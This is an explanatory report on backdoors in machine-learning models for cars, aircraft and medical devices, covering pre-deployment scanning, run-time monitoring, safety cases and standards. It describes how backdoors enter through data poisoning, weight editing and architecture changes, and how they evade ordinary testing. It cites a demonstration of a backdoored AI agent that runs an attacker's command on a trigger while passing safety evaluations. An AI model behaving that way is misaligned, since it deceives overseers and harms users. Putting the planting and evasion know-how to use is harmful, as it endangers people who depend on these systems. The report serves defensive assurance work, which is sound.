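# Detecting backdoors in safety-critical machine learning: validation before deployment and monitoring in operation

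## What a backdoor is and how it enters a safety-critical system

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes the model behave as an attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass the tests a buyer or developer would ordinarily run. Some writers call backdoors trojans. Backdoors matter most in safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft, hospital equipment and the control rooms of industrial plants, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone.

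Machine learning is open to this kind of tampering because developers don't write a model's rules by hand. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that an input passes through. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. If some of those examples carry a rule the developer didn't want, the rule ends up in the weights, where no one can read it like a line of code.

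### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard illustration comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained one clean version and several backdoored versions of a traffic-sign detector. The detector finds American traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The target behaviour, meaning what the model does when the trigger is present, was to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

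Two measures describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour occurs. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input with correct label *y*, *T(x)* the same input with the trigger added, and *t* the attacker's target label. Clean accuracy is then the probability that *f(x) = y*, and attack success rate is the probability that *f(T(x)) = t*. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) use the same measures under slightly different names in their survey *Backdoor Learning*, and point out that the attacker wants both to be high.

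| Detector | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A buyer who asked for an average accuracy of 85% would have accepted all three backdoored detectors. The bomb version lost 12 points of accuracy on speed-limit signs, but a buyer could notice that loss only by comparing it with an equivalent detector trained without a backdoor, which someone who buys a model from outside does not usually have.

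Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a still photo of one sign and no moving car, so it doesn't give a failure rate for driving. It does show that a trigger can be a physical object as well as an edit to an image file.

### Errors, adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs

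Even the detector without a backdoor got about one sign in ten wrong. Ordinary errors like these occur across the inputs a system encounters, so a large, representative test set gives a fair estimate of how often they happen. A backdoor causes failures only when the trigger is present. A test set without the trigger cannot show how often these failures will happen, and in operation the attacker decides when they occur.

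An adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a weakness in an honestly trained model. Stickers can do this too, but the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool the model. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger freely and builds the response to it into the model. Gu and colleagues therefore compare adversarial examples to bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. Because a backdoor requires someone to interfere with the particular model or its data, defenders can use records of where the model came from as evidence of whether it has one.

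A model may also give a wrong output for an input unlike anything in its training data, such as a sign covered in snow, but nobody chose that output. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Detecting them overlaps mathematically with detecting backdoors. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats clean and triggered data as draws from two probability distributions, so searching for a backdoor means looking for departures from the clean one. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may therefore catch some triggers, but it won't catch all of them, because a trigger can be an ordinary object. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes attacks triggered by a red car in the scene or a pair of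 glasses on a face.

According to the same report, models sometimes learn false shortcuts from data no one has tampered with, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Strictly speaking, a backdoor must be planted by an attacker. The distinction may matter less to a safety engineer, since a model with an exploitable shortcut is defective whether the shortcut was planted or learned by accident.

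### Three routes into a model

Reese and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by the part of the model that the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker slips altered examples into the training set, and the model learns the backdoor when the developer trains it. This is the most common method in the research literature, and it doesn't require the attacker to modify the finished model.

An attacker who can access a model's stored weights can edit them directly instead of tampering with the training data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported a demonstration of this in November 2026. Microsoft's researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active units in a language model, without retraining it, and made an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) execute an attacker's command when the trigger appeared.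 The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. An attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company trains for itself are also exposed.

The third route is the architecture. The attacker alters one of the standard components that the input passes through and leaves the weights unchanged, so an inspection of the weights alone would miss the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this route less common but highly insidious.

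Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights, although the same download may contain both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware, which runs on the host computer when somebody loads the file and against which malware scanners are the first defence. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for these scanners to find.

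### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls. This made very large models look safer, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption that the percentage is what matters, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained 72 models in total, including variations and repeats.

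A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

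In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, a harmless target behaviour. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each successive piece of text is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged, and the poisoned models ended training with rises above 200. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

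The choice also limits the finding. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and in a side experiment with a different target behaviour, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one simple behaviour in text models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it cannot be carried over to a network that processes camera images or medical scans.

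Two experiments from 2026 reached different results on whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful target behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text in models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models further on entirely clean data. The backdoor survived in the largest model. With one trigger, 92.7% of prompts produced the target behaviour at least once in 32 attempts; with another, 10.5% did. These figures are higher than a single-attempt success rate would be, because a prompt counts as a success if any of its 32 attempts works. The experiment also used far more poisoned text, about 100 million tokens (word fragments) compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents.

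*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite outcome. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The two results can both be right, since the poison entered at different stages and trained different behaviours. A developer who inherits a model still cannot count on later clean training to remove a backdoor.

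### Why outside models matter in safety-critical systems

Most writers informally agree on the core meaning of "safety-critical". Linux Magazine's *Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of automated driving, where wrong decisions can become life-threatening. Few organisations build the models for such systems entirely themselves. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) describes a supply chain of data, pre-trained models and software frameworks, any part of which can affect security and therefore safety.

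The more of a model's development a company leaves to outsiders, the less it can do to defend against a backdoor and the more freedom an attacker has. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, a company that takes only a dataset from outside can still clean the data and control the training. A company that rents a training platform loses control of the training but can examine and modify the finished model. One that downloads a ready-made model has the weights but knows little about how they were produced, and one that only sends queries to a supplier's server cannot inspect even the weights.

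Fine-tuning does not restore the lost control. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who downloads the backdoored American detector and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish signs. On clean images, the retrained detector was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a backdoor-free American detector. On images with the sticker, the accuracy of the first fell to 61.6% and that of the second to 70.2%. Retraining on clean data had made the backdoor weaker and less precise but had not removed it.

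Backdoors also raise a concern specific to safety engineering because they undermine redundancy. Designers often duplicate parts, assuming that independent parts rarely fail at the same time. Two copies of a backdoored model are not independent, because the same trigger activates the backdoor in both, as well as in every other vehicle or device that runs the model.

No backdoor has been publicly confirmed in the weights of a fielded safety-critical system. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and TrojAI's detection methods had found no coordinated attack when tried on models from public repositories. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft has not seen attackers use the weight-editing technique that its researchers demonstrated.

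Researchers have found models carrying malicious code in a public repository. Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* describes unprotected software stores that belonged to smart-city operators and contained traffic-inspection models. The company found them before attackers exploited them. Neither case is a backdoor in the sense used here, though someone could use an unprotected store to swap one model for another.

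The lack of recorded cases is only slightly reassuring. A backdoor whose trigger never appears leaves no trace, and one that is triggered may look like an ordinary error unless investigators keep the input and examine the model. Nobody knows what share of deployed models contain a backdoor.

### Before service and during it

Defenders can look for a backdoor at two stages, before deployment and during operation. In offline validation, an examiner checks the model, its data and its origin before the model goes into service, and again before each update. The examiner may have the weights, the files and sometimes the training data, and can spend hours or weeks on them, but does not have the trigger. The examiner then accepts or rejects the model as a whole.

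Online monitoring checks inputs, internal activity and outputs while the system is running. If an attacker uses the backdoor, the data the monitor receives now contains the trigger. But there is little time to detect it. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the driving software needs most of that. The monitoring only has to establish whether to trust the model's output on one input, which is a much narrower decision than in offline validation.

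Pichler and colleagues distinguish model-level detection, which checks whether a model contains a backdoor, from input-level detection, which checks whether a particular input carries a trigger. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Microsoft recommends combining evaluation before release, monitoring in production and a secure development pipeline as layers of defence.

### How to read a detector's score

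Most detectors, offline or online, give each case a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector examines four backdoored models and five clean ones. The backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four backdoored models, a true positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five clean models, a false positive rate of 20%. With the threshold lowered to 0.25, it flags all four backdoored models, but it also flags two clean ones, which raises the false positive rate to 40%.

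ROC-AUC, which doesn't require a fixed threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the backdoored model has the higher score in 17, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

A detector can have a respectable ROC-AUC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 108 false alarms an hour even with no attacker present. In offline screening, if one model in a thousand were backdoored, a detector with the 20% false positive rate from the example would wrongly flag about 200 of the clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would score perfectly if tested only on backdoored ones. Yet Pichler and colleagues observe that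 the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models and omit the false positive rate on clean ones.

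## Why ordinary testing misses backdoors and what evidence is needed instead

A failure rate estimated from a test holds only while the inputs in service resemble those in the test. Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can add it to the inputs at will, and the actual failure rate can then be far higher than the estimate.

### What a test result measures

A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it meets in service. Let *P(x)* be the probability that the next input is *x*. The model's failure probability is the sum of *P(x)* over every input it gets wrong. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that this sum is the probability of failure on demand, an established measure in functional safety.

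Suppose a car's sign detector fails on 1% of signs by day and 5% at night, and 80% of the signs it processes are in daylight. Its failure probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If the car then moves to a place with long winter nights, where half the signs it passes are in the dark, the failure probability rises to 3%, although the model is the same.

Testers estimate the failure probability from a sample. If *n* independent tests drawn from the operational profile produce no failures, the rule of three lets testers be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 3/*n*. This is because a system with failure probability *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen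 a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases. For a million tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in a million.

If the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance in one input in a billion, the chance that a million tests include the trigger is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%. The backdoored model will almost certainly pass. An attacker has good reason to choose a trigger this rare, because a backdoor's designer wants to minimise accidental activation, as Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

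Let *q* be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, *s* the attack success rate and *e* the error rate on all other inputs. The failure probability is then

*p* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *e*

During testing, the probability *q* that an input contains the trigger is one in a billion. With an attack success rate of 90%, about the rate for the detector backdoored with a yellow square in *BadNets*, the backdoor adds 0.9 failures per billion inputs, far below the limit of 3 per million. That limit is correct as long as triggers appear only by chance. Once an attacker puts the sticker on a stop sign, *q* is 1 for every car that approaches it, and the detector misreads about 90% of images of that sign, which is 300,000 times the limit from the test.

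Testing more inputs is not a practical way to find a backdoor. Testers would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. A detector as accurate as the clean one in *BadNets* would make about 300 million ordinary errors on those inputs, and someone would have to separate them from the few errors the trigger caused.

Even without an attacker, testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) estimates that supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. It also states that such estimates require the future to resemble the past, including in how much the system is exposed to attack. Engineers can reduce the testing they need by starting from a justified degree of confidence in the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous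 Systems* (2021) describes a conservative form of Bayesian inference that combines this prior confidence with the failure-free miles a vehicle has driven. For a backdoor, though, the prior confidence has to come from knowing who handled the data and the model, because failure-free miles without the trigger provide almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

Testers can also include possible triggers in the test. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that developers catalogue the situations a system must handle, including adversarial attacks. If a tester tries the sticker that triggers the backdoor, a few images will expose it. But the tester has to guess the sticker, and a model that reads signs correctly with a thousand different stickers may still misread them with another.

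### Random faults, systematic faults and attacks

Safety engineers already recognize that some failures are easier to describe with a probability than others. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic faults, such as mistakes in specification or design. A worn relay may fail on any day, and its maker can estimate the failure rate from thousands of similar relays. A design mistake is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The car industry's functional-safety standard sets a numerical measure for random hardware failures. *SISSA* (2024) reports that the standard treats systematic failures as hard to quantify by probability.

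A backdoor is a systematic fault, because every copy of the model contains it, but an attacker can activate it on purpose. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish malicious faults from natural faults and from human mistakes and bad decisions. They class logic bombs and trapdoors as malicious faults introduced during development. In their terms, a fault is dormant until it produces an error, and the input that activates it is its activation pattern. A backdoor's trigger is thus an activation pattern that the attacker chose in advance.

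Hazard assessment usually combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. A likelihood estimated from past failures can be badly wrong for a malicious act. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) gives the example of the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units. It very rarely fails by accident, but an intruder who gains access to it can easily make it fail. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes the opponent as someone trying to make things "fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". A reliability test averages over times and places, so it cannot represent an opponent who chooses when and where to cause a failure.

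Car-security engineers therefore rate how feasible an attack is. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) describes ratings from very low to high, based on factors such as the equipment and access an attacker needs. One method takes the most demanding requirement from the steps along the attack path. In the stop-sign attack, a sticker costs almost nothing and anyone can reach a roadside sign, so the hard step is planting the backdoor. A developer can make the whole attack harder by controlling access to the training data and the model. Once someone has planted the backdoor, however, an attacker only needs to place the sticker, and the original rating no longer applies.

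### Requirements drawn from one hazard

A safety assessment starts with a hazard, here a vehicle ignoring a stop sign, and works towards the evidence needed to show that the risk is acceptable. A backdoor can cause this hazard in more than one way, because an object detector has to find each object as well as label it. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes misclassification, in which the detector finds the sign but gives it the wrong label, from disappearance, in which it doesn't report the sign at all. It also describes backdoors that make the detector report objects that aren't there. A phantom stop sign could make a car brake suddenly in traffic, which is a separate hazard that needs its own analysis.

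Six requirements follow from the ignored stop sign.

1. The developer states a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach and what the target behaviour may be. For the stop sign, it might cover an outsider who poisons training images or supplies a pre-trained model, then places an object on or near a sign so that the detector misreads or misses it. It might exclude someone who paints over the sign, since that would defeat an honest model too. The developer also has to decide whether the attacker's access ends at delivery. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) considers both an attacker who uploads a backdoored model to a sharing platform and one who alters a model's parameters while it is running.

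2. The developer can show where the model came from. The evidence includes the sources of the training data, any pre-trained model, the people who could change either, and a digital fingerprint of the finished file, a short code that changes if the file does. A matching fingerprint proves that the car received the file the examiners approved. It doesn't prove that the file was clean when they approved it, and a check made only at delivery misses an attacker who alters the running model.

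3. The developer scans the model for backdoors using a method with known error rates on the attacks in the threat model. A good score on image classifiers is not enough. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), many scans for classifiers assume one label per image, an assumption that fails for a detector reporting several objects at once. Two existing scans built for object detectors have gaps of their own: one doesn't cover every kind of attack, and the other works only with models that first propose regions of the image and then classify them. For the stop sign, the developer needs true and false positive rates on detectors of the same design, with both misclassification and disappearance backdoors.

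4. A run-time check raises an alarm while there is still time to act. Suppose the camera can first read the sign from 50 metres and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 24 metres to stop. The remaining 26 metres take 1.9 seconds, and the detector, the check and the start of braking must all fit into that time. At 80 km/h the car needs about 62 metres to stop, so even an instant alarm at 50 metres would come too late. The developer would have to lower the speed limit for automated driving, use a camera that reads signs from further away, or find another source of information about the junction.

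5. The vehicle has a safe response to the alarm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, treat detecting an error and recovering from it as separate parts of a monitor, each with its own design problems. An alarm that only writes to a log leaves the hazard exactly as it was. The response, such as slowing down, also has to work without the output that the monitor has just flagged.

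6. The developer repeats the work after each update. Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance, including every modification made while a system is in use, as a form of development, which means that new development faults can enter with it. The statistical evidence also expires: *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that a software update or a changed environment can break the assumption of a constant failure rate. The rule should list the changes that restart the work. New weights obviously belong on the list, and so do a new camera, a new alarm threshold and a newly published attack that the old scan was never tested on.

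The fourth requirement is harder to write down than the others. Ferreira and colleagues explain the difficulty using a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Engineers can turn this objective into a simple check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects. In a car's automatic emergency brake, the laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, and stopping for everything would make the car unusable. The problem is worse for a stop sign, because its meaning lies entirely in how it looks. A laser can detect a flat object on a pole, but the car needs a model, a map or a person to establish that it means stop.

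### The safety case

A safety case organises this evidence into an argument. The National Academies explain that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. For this hazard, the top claim could be: "On the stated roads, at the stated speeds and against the stated attackers, the risk that a backdoor makes the vehicle ignore a stop sign is acceptably low." Six smaller claims support it.

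| Claim | Evidence | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the credible attackers, triggers and target behaviours | Hazard analysis, reviewed by people outside the development team | Offline |
| The vehicle runs the approved model, and its sources are known | Records of data, models and access; fingerprints | Offline, with integrity checks online |
| A scan capable of finding the relevant backdoors found none | Error rates on comparable detectors; the result for this model | Offline |
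| The monitor flags a triggered sign before the deadline | Detection rates, false alarms and timing on the vehicle's own computer | Calibrated offline, answered online for each input |
| After an alarm, the vehicle reaches a safe state without the suspect output | Track tests and simulations; records of alarms in service | Tested offline, carried out online |
| The evidence applies to the current version | List of changes; repeated scans and tests | Offline before each update, with service data from online |

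The fourth row is marked both ways because a monitor needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm, and setting one takes offline work. *TMT* (2026) describes a run-time detector for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It first runs the robot on tasks without a trigger and records the highest suspicion score in each run. For one of the detector's two checks, it sets the threshold at the level that 99% of these scores fall below, plus a margin based on how much the scores vary. If the runs don't resemble service conditions well, the threshold will be wrong. The operational profile therefore matters for the monitor too, although here it mainly affects the number of false alarms.

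An assessor should be careful when combining the rows, because the scan and the monitor may miss the same attacks. Suppose the scan misses one relevant backdoor in five and the monitor misses one triggered input in ten. If the misses are independent, an attack gets past both one time in fifty. If the backdoors that escape the scan are also the ones whose triggers escape the monitor, the rate could be as high as one in ten. An attacker who knows how both methods work has good reason to look for a backdoor that escapes both. The developer can multiply the two rates only after testing the scan and the monitor on the same attacks.

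A service record without alarms is also limited evidence against a backdoor, because it may mean only that nobody used the trigger. Bensalem and colleagues recommend using recorded run-time data where offline verification is insufficient, for example to estimate whether a system can run without failure for the next hour. This is sensible for ordinary failures, but the rule of three is no more valid for backdoors in operation than in the laboratory.

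### The objection that no evidence is enough

A critic can accept every row of the table and still reject the top claim, because the threat model may leave out the real attacker, the records may be forged and the scan may miss the backdoor. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions under which whole families of detection methods cannot find a backdoor, and cautions against relying too heavily on detection after training. No finite collection of tests, scans and records can rule out a backdoor, so the critic would conclude that the safety case only makes an unknown risk look managed.

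The critic is right about the first step, and a safety case that claimed the model contained no backdoor should be rejected. But the top claim is about the risk of an ignored stop sign, which depends on what the vehicle does as well as on what the model contains. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that assurance should focus on using AI safely, whereas much current work focuses on making the AI itself safe. Their earlier report recommends guards and layers of defence that minimise the trust placed in machine learning.

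Two measures can limit the harm from a backdoor in a stop-sign detector, even if nobody knows whether the backdoor exists. First, a reliable map could record which junctions require a stop. If the detector mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the car can stop anyway because of the map, and the attack causes no collision. Second, a car with no other source of information can slow down. Approaching an unclear junction at 25 km/h instead of 50 km/h cuts the car's kinetic energy to a quarter.

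The reply is only as strong as these measures, which don't exist everywhere. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may not be on the map, which leaves the camera as the only source. An aircraft in flight can't stop, while a car can usually slow down or stop. The severity estimate must also cover the whole fleet, because an attacker could place the trigger at many junctions on the same day. If the developer can't limit the harm in such conditions, the claim depends on the likelihood of a backdoor, which nobody can defensibly quantify, so the developer should exclude those conditions from the approved use.

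## What safety standards and regulators require

As of December 2026, no rule or standard in force for cars, aircraft, medical devices or industrial plants requires a particular scan for backdoors, or sets a minimum share of backdoored models that a scan must catch. Either requirement could settle how much evidence is enough, which a safety case alone does not. The EU's AI Act comes closest because its binding text names data and model poisoning, but the duties concerning them start in December 2027 at the earliest.

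The documents differ in legal force. A law or regulation binds everyone within its scope. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Regulators also publish guidance on the evidence they expect, but applicants can make their case another way.

### Road vehicles

The car industry handles safety and security in separate documents. The safety document for AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers dangerous behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies", meaning that the model isn't good enough at its task. A backdoor is a systematic fault, so it arguably falls within this scope. But neither the scope nor any of the headings mentions attacks, and the introduction's table of related publications includes no security standard.

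Before deployment, the developer must write an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle. ISO explains that it cannot give detailed requirements for acceptable risk because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast, so each project makes its own argument. The developer must provide evidence for confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality". A backdoor is unintended functionality from the developer's point of view, so a strict assessor could read this requirement as a duty to look for one.

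*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, shows how a developer could follow the process without looking for backdoors. It applies the specification to a stop-sign detector, with pass marks set by the developer. Analysts first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then work out how often the detector may miss any single sign. Because each sign appears in many camera frames, they require the detector to identify it correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They then combine this requirement with limits on false detections and position errors in a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across a listed range of rain, fog, glare, obscuration and damage.

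The 95% requirement also applies to signs with stickers. A detector with the yellow-square backdoor from *BadNets* would read a stickered stop sign correctly in only about one frame in ten, so it would fail to meet the requirement. The developer wouldn't find out, because the verification images vary the weather, the light and the condition of the sign but don't have to include the sticker.

A backdoor could enter this detector in at least two ways. The first is through the training images, about 52,000 pictures from German roads whose labels the developer checks by random sampling. If an attacker had poisoned 100 of those pictures and the staff sampled 200, they would have about a 32% chance of drawing at least one poisoned picture. The second is through the starting weights, which come from an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this choice by the similarity of the driving scenes. In *BadNets*,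 a backdoor survived this kind of reuse when the researchers retrained a detector of American traffic signs on Swedish ones. The example includes no check of the truck's weights for backdoors.

None of the requirements Hawkins quotes would make a developer scan for backdoors. However, Hawkins's example covers only part of the specification and only errors caused by the model's own shortcomings, so a full assurance argument could contain more.

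For vehicles on the road, ISO/PAS 8800's clause on operation covers field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and revalidation and reapproval of retrained models. These activities could reveal a backdoor after an incident if someone keeps the images from before the incident. ISO already lists the document for revision.

The security standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks. It requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risk throughout a vehicle's life but prescribes no particular technology or solution. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), a presentation by a vehicle engineering company, describes the standard's requirements on verification and validation as "very high-level". A technical report in preparation will give more guidance, but it will not be binding.

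*AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), from GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices, lists data poisoning and supply-chain attacks on models as threats to vehicle security. It recommends measures such as cleaning the training data, verifying suppliers and keeping a list of the model's components. These measures make a backdoor harder to plant, but they don't include scanning the finished model for one.

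UN Regulation 155 makes vehicle cybersecurity a legal requirement in the EU and other countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Manufacturers must have a certified cybersecurity management system and, for each vehicle type, assess the risks, put protections in place and test them. They must then monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's annex of threats covers manipulated vehicle software and data but does not mention training data poisoning.

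The safety and security documents can both fail to cover backdoors, because a backdoor is an attack whose effect looks like a perception error. Safety engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 know how to test a detector, but they mainly look for unintentional weaknesses. Security engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 consider attackers, but the standard includes no method for examining a model's weights. Neither document assigns the backdoor scan to a team, so car manufacturers need to make one team responsible for it.

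### Aviation

Aviation has binding rules on information security, but its AI rules are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the main proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the chapter of the AI Act that includes the article on poisoning. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would bring this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

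EASA also publishes concept papers to guide applicants before binding rules exist. The second issue, from March 2024, includes information-security objectives that EASA adjusts to the level of risk. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

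In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions a regulator might ask. Before approval, the regulator would ask how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the training data, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones. After deployment, it would ask how the operator detects cyber threats, unexpected behaviour and declining performance. The paper does not specifically mention poisoning, and it sets no threshold for passing any of the questions.

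EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. An organisation that fully and independently checks the output of an AI-based tool may not need to qualify the tool. Independent checks are useful against backdoors too, because they can catch a wrong output even if nobody knows that a trigger caused it, as long as they don't rely on a copy of the same model.

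The joint industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, are writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. It will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems and ground equipment that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that June, still lists it as under development.

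EUROCAE's *WG-114* working-group page lists a separate draft report on information security for AI in aviation, due at the end of 2026. A developer who wants to cover backdoors will probably need both documents, as carmakers do.

According to EASA, the binding security rules for European aviation, known as Part-IS, apply from 16 October 2025 mainly to organisations that design and produce aircraft, and from 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic services, among others. These organisations must manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. Tampering with a model's training data would be such a risk, but the rules don't specify a test for backdoors.

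In the United States, too, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the transport department's library, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most new AI-enabled medical devices may go on sale. It issued draft guidance on these devices on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The draft recommends what to include in an application and how to design, develop and maintain the device. The 67-page document covers the device's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

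The draft appears not to have become final. The FDA's device centre put the final version on the B-list of its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. Even a final version would not be binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as stating that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". In practice, a manufacturer that ignores guidance can expect more questions from reviewers.

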